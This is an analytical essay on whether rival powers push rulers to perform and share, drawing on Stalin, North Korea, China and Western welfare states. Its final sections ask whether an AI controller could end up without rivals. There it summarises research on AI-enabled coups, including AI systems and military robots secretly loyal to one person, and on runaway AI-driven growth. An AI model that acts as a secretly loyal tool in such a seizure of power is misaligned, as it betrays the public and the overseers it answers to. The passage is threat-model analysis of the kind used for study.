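On 4 February 1931 Stalin addressed a conference of factory directors and industrial officials who had just promised to raise output by 45% in a single year. In 1930 they had achieved 25%, against a target of 31–32%. He told them the country could not slow down, because those who fall behind get beaten, and he listed the foreigners who had beaten Russia, from the Mongol khans to the Japanese barons (Stalin 1931, *The Tasks of Business Executives*). He said the Soviet Union was "fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries" and had ten years to catch up or "go under".

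The threat made any request for a slower pace sound like a willingness to see the country conquered. It also gave him someone to blame when production fell short, since he told the directors that enemies abroad were constantly tempting the older engineers to commit sabotage.

Stalin admitted that Soviet industry was decades behind, but he did not compare the living standards of Soviet and Western workers. The Great Depression helped him, because he could truthfully say that production was falling across the capitalist world while Soviet output rose. A demonstration effect depends on a foreign society looking attractive, and the West looked less attractive than usual in 1931.

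Stalin had already used the danger of war to justify taking more grain from the peasants. In July 1928 he asked the Central Committee how the country could fight Poland at the front while fighting peasants in the rear for emergency supplies, and said the army needed reserves for at least six months. The state began forcing peasants into collective farms the following year. Famine killed millions of people in 1932 and 1933.

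Whitewood argues that historians have underestimated fear of Poland as a reason for these policies. Other reasons included bad harvests, disappointing growth under the New Economic Policy and the party's belief that socialism required large state-owned industry. The foreign threat seems to have made a programme many Communists already wanted look urgent, and made the suffering it caused easier to excuse.

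The speech is better evidence that the regime was under strong pressure to perform than that Stalin forecast the war accurately. Germany's invasion in June 1941, a little over ten years later, made him look far-sighted, but the attack he feared in 1931 was from Poland and its supposed Western backers. Hitler was not yet in power, and Japan did not invade Manchuria until that September. The armed forces bought more than twenty times as many weapons in 1940 as in 1930, which meant hunger and lower consumption for peasants and workers.

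### Killing potential enemies before a war

In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet police arrested about 1.6 million people for supposed political crimes, and the state executed nearly half of them. Harrison, in *The Dictator and Defense*, agrees with the historian Oleg Khlevniuk that Stalin wanted to destroy a "fifth column" before the coming war. The phrase dates from 1936, when a Nationalist general in the Spanish Civil War said that sympathisers inside Madrid would deliver the city to his four advancing columns. Stalin's victims included former rich peasants, religious believers, members of banned parties, and ethnic minorities such as Poles and Germans. Many had done nothing against the state, but Stalin thought they might once an invasion began. Molotov, his prime minister at the time, said "so what if one or two extra heads were chopped off" when he defended the policy decades later.

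Harrison uses a model to explain why a foreign threat might lead to such violence. A dictator has to prevent both invasion and revolt, and can use armed force and repression to do it. Armed force works better against invaders and repression works better against rebels, but each also helps with the other danger. Rebels have less hope if no foreign army can rescue them, and an invader expects less help if the likely collaborators are dead. Repression is also faster, since Stalin could start mass arrests within weeks, while building up an army and its factories takes years.

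Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of armed force gives a dictator 2 points of safety from invasion and 1 from revolt, while each unit of repression gives 1 point against invasion and 2 against revolt. He needs 30 points against each danger, so 10 units of each tool are just enough. A new enemy appears, and he now needs 36 points against invasion and 33 against revolt. With time to prepare, he would raise armed force to 13 units and leave repression at 10. If he cannot yet raise armed force above 10, he needs 16 units of repression to be safe from invasion. Preventing a revolt would take only 11.5, so the other 4.5 make up for the army he does not yet have. Once he has rearmed, he can reduce repression to 10 again.

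Harrison's figures for the 1930s follow roughly this pattern. They leave out millions of people whom the state deported or imprisoned in other ways.

| Year | Weapons bought (1937 = 100) | People sentenced by the security agencies | Of whom sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 12 | 208,069 | 20,201 |
| 1932 | 51 | 141,919 | 2,728 |
| 1934 | 77 | 78,999 | 2,056 |
| 1936 | 97 | 274,670 | 1,118 |
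| 1937 | 100 | 790,665 | 353,074 |
| 1938 | 156 | 554,258 | 328,618 |
| 1939 | 240 | 63,889 | 2,552 |
| 1940 | 272 | 71,806 | 1,649 |

The fall in executions after 1938 is the best evidence for the model. Stalin stopped the mass operations in November 1938, as weapons production was rising quickly. If fear of war alone had driven the killing, it should have continued in 1939, when war was closer than ever. Executions rose again after the German invasion, to 23,278 in 1942.

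The model explains 1937 less well. It predicts extra repression when a threat is sudden, but by 1935 Germany could no longer hide the scale of its rearmament. Stalin had leading Red Army commanders tried for treason in June 1937, which damaged the armed force that was supposed to replace repression. The article *What Stalin's Great Terror can tell us about Russia today*, in The Conversation, accepts the fifth-column motive but judges that the terror greatly weakened the country. Harrison acknowledges that close parallels are rare and tend to follow civil wars, which may have removed the usual moral limits on rulers. Fear of invasion helps explain whom Stalin killed and why he stopped, but other rulers who feared invasion have not killed on this scale.

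### Did Western hostility delay reform?

The siege effect was much weaker after Stalin's death, but George Kennan thought it still slowed change in Moscow. Kennan was the American diplomat whose 1947 article is widely seen as the origin of containment, the US policy of resisting Soviet expansion. When Republicans claimed in 1992 to have won the Cold War, he called the claim "intrinsically silly" in *Neither major party can claim credit for ending the Cold War* (Deseret News, 1992).

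Kennan's main example was the U-2, an American spy plane that the Soviet Union shot down in 1960. He believed the incident humiliated Khrushchev, discredited his relatively moderate policies and forced him to sound more hostile to protect his position. Kennan argued that American militarism repeatedly strengthened Soviet hard-liners over the next 25 years, and that the party and police tightened their controls whenever Soviet leaders thought the United States wanted a military outcome. He blamed America's threatening tone more than its weapons, some of which he considered prudent.

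He says that no great country can decisively influence another's internal politics, but also that American policy held back Soviet liberalisation for decades. This weakens his argument, because if the United States could delay reform that much, it is harder to rule out that it could also have hastened reform. Still, the Soviet arms ministries used SDI to get money for their own projects, which fits his view of who benefited from American threats.

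Others thought sustained pressure had been necessary. Brzezinski, who had been President Carter's national security adviser, described the conflict in *The Cold War and Its Aftermath* (1992) as non-lethal warfare over control of Europe and Asia, and wrote that both sides knew effective containment could decide it. Schweizer also thought pressure had been necessary, and later admissions by hard-liners such as Yazov lend this view some support.

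The expense of competing with the West gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course, but opponents of change had a reason to resist because they feared attack. The dates support both points. The Politburo chose Gorbachev in March 1985, after several years of American rearmament and harsh speeches, when Kennan's argument would lead us to expect a hard-liner. But his colleagues did not know how far he would go, and he won approval for contested elections only in 1988, after the missile treaty had reduced tension.

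### North Korea

North Korea shows how large an income gap with its rival a regime can survive. South Korea's central bank estimates that income per head in 2025 was 1.87 million won in the North and 52.57 million in the South, about 28 times as much (The Korea Times, *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025*, 2026). In 1976 the average American consumed only about three times as much as the average Soviet citizen.

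These estimates are rough. The North publishes no national accounts, so the bank applies South Korean prices to production data from South Korean agencies, as NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* explains. Some experts find the results too optimistic, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea's Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*. But even if North Koreans' true income were double the estimate, it would be only about 7% of the South Korean level.

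North Korea's government hides the South's wealth from its people as much as it can. It allows few people to travel abroad, fixes radios and televisions to state channels, and punishes people who distribute South Korean films, in some cases with death. Smuggled recordings still get in, so many North Koreans know that the South is richer. They can do little about it, because guards and fences close the southern border and the usual escape route runs through China, which sends back people it catches. Only about 34,000 North Koreans have settled in the South, out of a population of about 26 million.

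Nuclear weapons make an invasion of North Korea less likely, so its government has less need for an economy that could support a long war. But they can't be the only reason the government has survived. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, after surviving the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

Chinese support mattered more in those years. China has had a defence treaty with the North since 1961, provides most of its trade and supplies much of its oil, partly because it does not want an American ally on its border. Such support reduces what rulers need from their own subjects, as Tilly argued about governments armed by the superpowers. Russia has recently become a second patron. North Korea sent about 15,000 combat troops to support Russia's war in Ukraine. According to the Korea Economic Institute, weapons production for Russia helped raise the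 North's heavy and chemical output by 10.7% in 2024.

Reform would also be riskier for North Korea's leaders than it was for Gorbachev. If they opened the border, North Koreans could compare them with South Korea's government, which already claims the whole peninsula. East Germany faced a similar problem, and within a year of opening the Berlin Wall it had joined West Germany. Rivalry has still driven North Korea, a very poor country, to build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but it has done little for North Korean households.

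### China after 1978

China also had much richer neighbours, but its leaders decided to learn from them. Deng Xiaoping, who was becoming the country's dominant leader, visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978 and was impressed by their industry. The government then let farming households sell what they produced beyond a quota, and in 1980 it opened special zones to foreign investors. The best known was Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. Many thousands of people from the surrounding province had been fleeing to Hong Kong for better-paid work.

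The party intended to modernise without giving up power. In March 1979 Deng declared that its leadership was not open to question, and in June 1989 the army killed at least hundreds of people while suppressing protests in Beijing. Incomes rose greatly over the following decades, but the party did not allow competitive national elections or a free press.

Japan and Hong Kong were also richer than China in the 1960s, when Chinese politics went in the opposite direction. Harrison compares the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of persecution that Mao Zedong began in 1966, with Stalin's terror. China had recently broken with the Soviet Union, and the United States was bombing North Vietnam, one of China's few remaining allies. By 1978 the United States was becoming a partner against the Soviet Union, so learning from capitalist countries looked less like helping an enemy.

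China's economic policy changed only partly because the country faced less danger from abroad. Mao had died in 1976, and the Cultural Revolution had discredited his methods among many officials who had suffered under it. Successful neighbours gave China's leaders investors, export markets and proof that growth was possible, though the leaders might have wanted a new economic policy even without them.

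### The conditions for discipline

These cases suggest that rivalry disciplines rulers when they need something the rival has, cannot hide the comparison, and fear falling behind more than they fear reform. Acemoglu and Robinson describe this last trade-off in their model of blocking.

| Case | Did the rulers need what the rival had? | Could they hide the comparison? | Which did they fear more? | Result |
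|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in the 1930s | Yes, industrial technology | Mostly | Falling behind | Rapid armament and mass repression |
| Soviet Union in the late 1980s | Yes, technology, trade and credit | Less and less | Falling behind, for Gorbachev | Military cuts and political opening |
| North Korea | Less, because China and Russia helped | Mostly | Reform | Nuclear weapons and little reform |
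| China after 1978 | Yes, investment, technology and markets | Less and less | Falling behind | Market reform under party rule |

The conditions are easier to apply after the fact than in advance. We usually learn what rulers feared most from what they did, so the last condition is partly circular. Four cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions from those of the personalities of Stalin, Gorbachev, Deng and the Kim family. The second condition also depends on who sees the comparison. Stalin kept foreign living standards from the public but told his industrial managers how far behind they were, which was enough to create pressure to perform.

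In all four cases rulers improved, or tried to improve, something that mattered in the competition, whether tanks, missiles or exports. They gave ordinary people more only where their plans depended on those people's willing effort. Stalin could take grain by force, and his arms programme depended little on whether the peasants approved. Deng needed farmers to produce more than they had under compulsion, so he let them keep part of the gain, but his plans did not require them to vote.

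## What have rulers done when no strong rival remained?

The Soviet Union had a strong rival from the Second World War until it dissolved, so we cannot learn from its history how its leaders would have ruled without one. The Western countries, however, lost their main rival in 1991. If fear of communism had made their governments generous, they should have become less generous afterwards.

The British historian Eric Hobsbawm stated the boldest version of this claim in 1990. He attributed the welfare state, high wages and full employment to fear of the poor and of Soviet communism, and concluded that Stalin "was good for the common people in the West". *Guns and Butter* (Obinger and Schmitt, 2011), which tries to test the idea with statistics, quotes him at the start. But the fear, and the concessions it produced, began well before the Cold War.

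### Fear of revolution after 1917

In January 1919 Leon Trotsky invited radical parties and unions from selected countries to Moscow to found the Comintern, an organisation for spreading revolution. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) treat an invitation as a sign that a country's elite had reason to fear its workers. Among the 87 countries they compare, the legal limit on factory workers' normal weekly hours in 1919 was about 11 hours lower in countries with an invited group than in the others.

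Most of that gap was new. In the averages over time, it grew from three hours in 1916 to six in 1917 and twelve in 1919. Rasmussen and Knutsen also repeated the analysis as if the invitations had gone out in various earlier years, from 1889 to 1918, and found no clear effect, so the invited countries were probably not already heading for much shorter hours. The size of the gap depends partly on their convention of counting a country with no legal limit as having a 72-hour week. But invited countries were also about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law shortening hours in 1919, a result that does not depend on the convention.

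The result barely changes when the analysis allows for the share of the population in the armed forces, a check on whether governments were instead rewarding workers for fighting in the First World War. The evidence is weaker outside Europe, where the effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for a general European shift after 1919.

Norway stayed neutral in the war, and its politicians left unusually clear evidence of their motives. Radicals took over the Labour Party in 1918 and brought it into the Comintern. Parliament then unanimously passed the eight-hour day, which workers had demanded for decades, and adopted a fairer electoral system. When a Conservative minister introduced old-age pensions in 1923, he denied that they had anything to do with socialism and called them "policy aimed at the preservation of society".

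The fear faded in 1923 and 1924. Norway kept the reforms it had already enacted, but politicians dropped those they had only promised, including plans for social ownership of industry. This is the closest the Western record comes to an experiment in removing the threat, and it suggests that rulers stop making new concessions before they reverse old ones. Across all the countries, a gap of three to five hours in the working week remained in 1989. Rasmussen and Knutsen attribute part of it to the communist parties founded after 1919, which were there to defend the gains.

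Soviet Russia was fighting a civil war in 1919 and could not have conquered Norway, so it was not a peer rival. Norwegian politicians were afraid of their own workers, who had a foreign example to follow and might get foreign help. The case is good evidence of pressure to share, but the pressure depended on subjects who could plausibly revolt. The European kings Tilly describes similarly made concessions to people whose resistance they feared.

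### A welfare race?

By the 1960s the Soviet Union was a peer rival of the West, and public social spending in 18 rich countries rose from 10.6% of output in 1960 to 21.5% in 1990. Obinger and Schmitt tested whether competition between the blocs contributed to such growth, using data on 16 West European and five Soviet-bloc countries from 1961 to 1989.

The analysis relates each country's yearly change in social spending to the rival bloc's average change the year before. It allows for economic growth, income, employment, the number of old people and permanent differences between countries. The main estimate is that when average social spending in one bloc rose by one percentage point of output, spending in a typical country of the other bloc rose by an extra 0.28 points the following year.

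The estimate varies greatly by decade, and it is much weaker for the West alone.

| Period | Response of both blocs to each other | Response of Western countries to the East |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1960s | −0.15 | −0.31 |
| 1970s | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 1980s | 0.22 | 0.10 |

In the first column, the estimates for the whole period and the 1970s are statistically significant. In the second, only the 1970s estimate is. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that the blocs competed mainly in weapons in the 1960s and turned to welfare when relations improved. They may be right, but both blocs also had domestic troubles in the 1970s, with rising unemployment in the West and strikes in Poland. The result holds when the researchers allow for the oil crises and common trends, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

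Two other findings count against Hobsbawm's explanation. Countries near the Iron Curtain did not respond more strongly than distant ones, and neither did countries with strong communist parties. If fear of communism drove the spending, we would expect Finland and Italy to have responded more strongly than Ireland.

The East probably responded to the rivalry more than the West did. Obinger (2025), in *The Impact of System Competition on Social Policy*, argues that communist governments had to rely on material benefits because they offered no free elections and had promised workers a better life. Torp (2024), in *Kampf der Systeme*, finds that rivalry mattered much more for East German pensions than for West German ones. By the 1980s East Germany was spending more than a fifth of its state budget holding down the prices of basic goods. Harry Tisch, a member of its Politburo, said that East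 Germans wanted their own government's job security and education along with West Germany's department stores.

This is better evidence than anything in Soviet consumer policy that communist rulers were under pressure to share. But Obinger also attributes the spending to the uprisings in Eastern Europe. Brezhnev urged the allied governments to expand their social policies in 1971, just after riots had brought down the Polish party leader. Comparison with the West made people more discontented, but rulers seem to have acted once the discontent became dangerous.

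Rivalry could also make Western governments less generous. In the United States, conservatives after 1945 described the welfare state as a step towards socialism, and the anti-communist campaigns of the McCarthy era drove reform-minded officials out of government. Obinger thinks this slowed American welfare policy in the late 1940s and 1950s. Jacobin's *The Cold War Made It Harder for the Left to Win* (2022) argues that the conflict hindered social democratic reform in general by splitting the left.

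### Segregation and the American image

Soviet propaganda emphasized racial segregation in the United States, and American officials worried about its effect in Asia and Africa. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, the Justice Department told the judges in its brief that segregation damaged American prestige abroad, and asked them to consider racial discrimination "in the context of the present world struggle between freedom and tyranny". *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988), by the American legal historian Mary Dudziak, opens with these words. Her later work finds that federal officials knowingly responded to foreign criticism.

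Dudziak (1997) also argues in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that this pressure required little, because formal equality was enough to satisfy foreign critics. The ruling improved the American image abroad whether or not any school admitted black children. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to protect nine black students whom a mob and the state governor were keeping out of a high school. The Supreme Court backed desegregation there the following year, but the plan it upheld brought only a token number of black students into white schools.

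Stalin's 1936 constitution had a similar use. It promised Soviet citizens a range of social rights that mostly went unfulfilled, and Obinger cites research describing them as signals to foreign observers. A government competing for foreign admiration has a reason to look fair, and foreigners see its laws and speeches more easily than its classrooms.

Segregationists used the same rivalry to oppose civil rights. *Brown and Red* challenges the usual account by showing how central anti-communism was to the defence of segregation, whose supporters could portray civil rights campaigners as communist agents. Officials who worried about foreign opinion also faced lawsuits, boycotts and marches by black Americans. The Cold War gave the federal government an extra reason to support these campaigns, but black Americans had to organise them first.

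The survival of American civil rights law did not depend on the Soviet Union. In 2006, with no rival superpower to embarrass the country, Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act of 1965 by large majorities. The Supreme Court disabled one of the act's main provisions in 2013, over two decades after the Soviet collapse, for reasons unrelated to foreign opinion.

### After 1991

*Bringing the World Back In* sets out two opposite expectations about how losing the Soviet Union as a rival would affect Western welfare spending. It might grow if military spending had been taking money from it, or shrink if elites had supported it because they feared socialism. *The Cold War and the Development of Social Policy* (Petersen, Obinger and colleagues, 2026) includes both the contest for legitimacy and the trade-off between military and social spending among the ways the conflict shaped welfare, so both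 expectations could be partly right.

Western welfare states survived the end of the Cold War. Obinger finds both cuts and expansions. Germany, for example, introduced long-term care insurance in 1995 and cut benefits for the long-term unemployed in 2005. In most rich countries, social spending was a larger share of output in 2019 than in 1990, though ageing populations account for some of the increase.

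Inequality is a better candidate, since it did rise. *The Threat of Communism during Cold War* (Sant'Anna and Weller, 2019) studied the richest 1%'s share of income in 17 rich countries, excluding the United States, from 1950 to 1990. It listed 41 events in the spread or defence of communism, such as the Cuban revolution and the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and gave each more weight the closer it was to a country's capital. Nearby events were followed by a lower top share. In the paper's example, the suppression of the 1953 rising in East Berlin reduced the top 1%'s share by 0.08 percentage points in France and 0.19 in Denmark.

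These are small effects, since the top 1% received about 8% of income on average. Even the highest value of the threat measure in the data would imply a fall of only about half a percentage point. Some events on the list also may not have made communism more threatening. Soviet tanks in Budapest and Prague frightened Western elites, but according to Obinger they also discredited Western communist parties and so made revolution at home less likely.

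Sant'Anna and Weller also extended the data to 2005 and found a stronger relationship, but this still does not measure the effect of the Soviet collapse. Their method compares countries with one another and removes any change they all shared in a given period, and every Western country lost its rival at the same time. The list also has no events after 1989, so every country has the same threat score in the added years.

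Inequality in rich countries began to rise in the 1980s, while the Soviet Union still existed, which is a serious difficulty for the idea that it rose because the rival had gone. Average Western social spending in Obinger and Schmitt's data also peaked in the early 1980s and then declined. The difficulty remains even if communism lost its appeal long before the Soviet state collapsed, perhaps after 1956 or 1968. Its influence on Western welfare should then already have been fading in the 1970s, the only decade in which Obinger and Schmitt clearly detect it.

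The increase in inequality also has many other explanations. New technology and foreign competition reduced demand for less skilled workers, governments cut top tax rates, and finance grew. The economist Branko Milanovic, in Social Europe's *Did socialism keep capitalism equal*, lists the end of communism as one of five factors that could each explain the increase. These factors may not be independent, since a government that no longer feared its unions could more easily weaken them.

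The Western case thus offers modest evidence that a rival encourages sharing, but very little that sharing ends when the rival goes. It is a poor guide to how an unelected ruler would behave, because Western governments still faced voters, courts and newspapers after losing a foreign competitor in 1991. Pensioners, for example, could still vote to defend their pensions.

### One empire and many kingdoms

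Imperial China seems a closer comparison, because its rulers faced no elections and often had no neighbour of comparable size. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single government controlled the whole country for 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300, and after Rome fell nobody united much of it for more than a few decades.

Writers since Montesquieu have credited Europe's division into many states with its later wealth. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern economic growth became possible because no later empire restored Rome's monopoly of power, which left European states to compete. Jared Diamond made a similar argument about innovation. In an empire, he wrote, "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation", whereas in Europe an inventor or thinker rejected by one ruler could try another. Diamond's mechanism depends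 on people being able to leave rather than on rulers fearing defeat, though having many states makes both possible.

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes the two regions' different development to the threats they faced, which complicates the comparison. China's main threat came from one direction, the grasslands to the north, where mounted nomads could outmanoeuvre its infantry. A small state on that frontier could hardly pay for its own defence, but an empire could use taxes from the south to defend the north. Europe's attackers came from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, so separate states could each deal with the nearest threat.

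The historical record fits this model. In the long run, Chinese unification was 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points more likely for each additional nomadic attack per decade. China suffered 2.5 such attacks in an average decade, which would add about 16 to 21 points.

On this account, China was an empire because it had one very dangerous enemy, the steppe nomads. It could beat them in battle but not conquer them, since they had no cities to lose and could retreat across the steppe. The Mongols and later the Manchus conquered the whole country. But China usually lacked settled neighbours with similar economies, whose methods its rulers could copy and whose success its subjects could envy.

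Ko and colleagues conclude that unity benefited China, which avoided wasteful competition between states, taxed its people less than European rulers did, and had faster population growth in peacetime. If low taxes are a form of sharing, Chinese emperors shared more than European kings, who had to pay for constant wars. European subjects sometimes got parliaments and legal rights in return for their taxes, but many got nothing.

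Neither Europe nor China clearly suffered less from war. Wars were more frequent in Europe, and the Thirty Years War was as deadly as the worst Chinese conflicts. But before 1750 only two European wars killed more than five million people, compared with five in China. These death tolls are rough, and most of the victims died of hunger and disease. When China's single state collapsed, the whole country could collapse with it, whereas the collapse of one European kingdom did not bring down its neighbours. Ko and colleagues think these repeated setbacks were a major obstacle to lasting growth in China before 1800.

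Geography makes it harder still to isolate the effect of rivalry. *Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) presents a detailed model of Eurasia in which mountains, other terrain and the location of good farmland are enough to produce a united China and a divided Europe. The same features could also have affected trade and farming directly, so Europe might have developed differently from China even if their rulers had faced identical rivals.

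Comparing periods within China avoids some of this problem. The Song dynasty (960–1279) never controlled all of China and shared the region with powerful northern states. During Song rule, the Chinese developed gunpowder weapons and began to use paper money. In the 1430s the Ming dynasty ended its great ocean voyages, which Diamond treats as a typical decision of a ruler without competitors. But the Ming also needed money to defend the northern frontier against the Mongols, so the Mongol threat may have helped to end the voyages.

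### China without the steppe threat

The best Chinese example of rule without a strong rival came later. Russia expanded into Central Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and cut off the nomads' line of retreat. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Dzungars, the last great steppe power. For about eighty years, until Britain attacked in 1839, no neighbour seriously threatened the Chinese heartland.

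The Qing did not use this security to extract much more from their subjects. Taxes stayed low, and the population roughly doubled between 1750 and 1850. Even without a strong enemy abroad, emperors had to worry about peasant revolts and about distant officials who kept part of what they collected, and both gave them reason not to demand more.

The government itself grew weaker. Its revenue did not keep pace with the population, corruption spread, and the army needed about eight years to suppress the White Lotus rebellion, which began in 1796. We would expect this if performance pressure had fallen, but we cannot rule out other causes from eighty years of one dynasty's history. One such cause is the strain of governing twice as many people with about the same number of officials.

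China's rulers also had little reason to find out how far others had advanced. In 1793 the Qianlong emperor refused a British envoy's request for wider trade and wrote to George III that China did not need British manufactures. Britain was already building steam engines and mechanised cotton mills. In 1842, after steam-powered gunboats helped defeat the Qing forces, Qianlong's grandson had to open five ports and give up Hong Kong.

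## Could an AI controller be left without a peer rival?

The Qing emperors' long period without a strong rival ended when Britain attacked. An AI controller is a person, group, company or government that commands the most capable AI systems and can direct their use. It might be left without rivals in several ways. AI could speed up AI research until the controller's small lead became a huge one, or the controller's economy could outgrow everyone else's. The controller could also disable its rivals by force, or the rivals could agree to a merger or treaty that left only one project.

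### Taking over one country

An AI controller could dominate one country and still have strong rivals abroad, as Soviet leaders did throughout the Cold War. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, describes how a very small group might take over a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems could replace these people and be loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could also build military robots that are secretly loyal to him, or a few people could keep the best systems for planning and cyberattacks to themselves. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and thinks such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

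But a coup in Washington would leave China's government, AI companies and nuclear weapons intact. The new ruler would have to overcome these as well to be without a peer rival. A much larger economy might decide the economic contest, but it would not eliminate other countries' nuclear missiles.

### AI that improves AI

The first route depends on AI systems that do AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies progress at the same rate and the leader is three months ahead. The leader's systems then become good enough at research to make its progress ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point three months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken thirty months at the old rate. The follower then speeds up too and is still three months behind, but the difference between the two companies' systems is ten times as large as before.

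Thirty months before December 2026, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4o. A country with today's systems would have a great advantage over one with only GPT-4o, but that advantage might not last. If research ran into limits, the leader would slow down and the follower would catch up. The leader would have to turn its advantage into factories, weapons or territory before then.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly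 seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own discoveries.

The LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up on delayed work. The earlier figures fit this explanation. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, so the figure of seven compares 2026 with an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz still thinks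 the data should make us more confident that progress is accelerating.

Even a real acceleration at OpenAI would not show that its lead is growing, because its competitors may be accelerating too. Anthropic, another leading American AI company, has now published its own curve, which also falls. But companies test their models on different text and divide it into different units, so we cannot tell from the two curves who is ahead.

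### Outgrowing everyone else

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, about the American share, and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. It starts with one unit of output for every three elsewhere. To produce 90% of the world total, it needs nine units for every one elsewhere, so the ratio has to grow 27-fold. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year, so this takes about 14 years.

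| Leader's yearly growth | Yearly growth elsewhere | Years until leader has 50% | Years until leader has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14.2 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 20% | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| 100% | 80% | 10.4 | 31.3 |

An economy that doubled every year would need five years if other economies barely grew, but over thirty if they grew 80% a year. No large economy has sustained growth of even 30% a year, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed growth up greatly. He expects a large speed-up because AI and robots could do the work that people do now. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, and the growth rate would keep rising.

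In Davidson's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let k be 0.05, so that they begin by growing at 10% and 5% a year. The larger one has 67% of their combined output at the start, 75% after five years and 92% after nine. In year ten the formula makes its output infinite, so the model can describe only a limited period. But it shows how a lead that would stay constant under ordinary growth could widen by itself.

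Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy. If everyone had the same AI, a country with 25% of world output would fall behind the other 75%. Davidson concludes that the leader, or its trading bloc, would first need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that. He thinks the United States could get there alone, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would raise the American share from 25% to about 73%, though the share itself could not rise eightfold.

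The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers, since no country can make advanced computer chips alone. A sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere by two-thirds. Davidson thinks a country whose output was about to start doubling every year might accept that loss, or might avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Davidson considers it unlikely, though surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then, before a competitor caught up, it would have to build more physical capital (factories, machines and so on) than the roughly $400 trillion worth that everyone else has. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches human abilities, and at that rate the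 company would need almost nine years. He later added that a company might have much better AI by the time it began, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

A country could also make an economic lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when industry in space became practical might take at least 90% of the solar system's resources, and keep them even after other countries caught up in technology.

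### How long can a leader keep its methods to itself?

The objection that most troubles Davidson is that other countries would copy the leader. Suppose the leader doubles its output every year while the others grow 3% a year, until they learn its methods and double every year too. The leader's share of total output then stops rising.

| Delay before others grow as fast | Leader's final share if it grows 30% a year | Leader's final share if it grows 100% a year |
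|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 28% |
| 1 year | 30% | 39% |
| 3 years | 40% | 71% |

So unless the leader grew extraordinarily fast, it would have to guard its methods for years. Davidson doubts it could do this without a large government effort. When OpenAI announced o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, the published graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Foreign companies can train their own models on the answers from any model they can pay to use, and engineers can take apart a robot or chip once it is on sale.

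Companies seeking profit would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. A government that banned such sales would make its own country poorer, at least at first, and the ban would have to cover friendly democracies.

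A small group that had already taken power in a coup might still cut other countries off from its AI. Its takeover at home would make world dominance easier, because the obedient AI systems that replaced officials could also police every export. A bloc of democracies might also cut off authoritarian countries for security reasons, as the United States and its allies have begun to do with chips.

Spying might also become harder. A foreign agency can now recruit any of hundreds of researchers, but if AI systems did all the research, few people would know anything worth stealing. The agency would have to break into the computers, which the leader's AI would be defending. This argument is stronger for a short burst of software progress than for the years of building that would have to follow, because a national network of factories and power stations is much harder to hide.

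### The race in December 2026

Open-weight models make copying even easier, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. For each open model, he found the date when a public closed model first matched its score on a common index.

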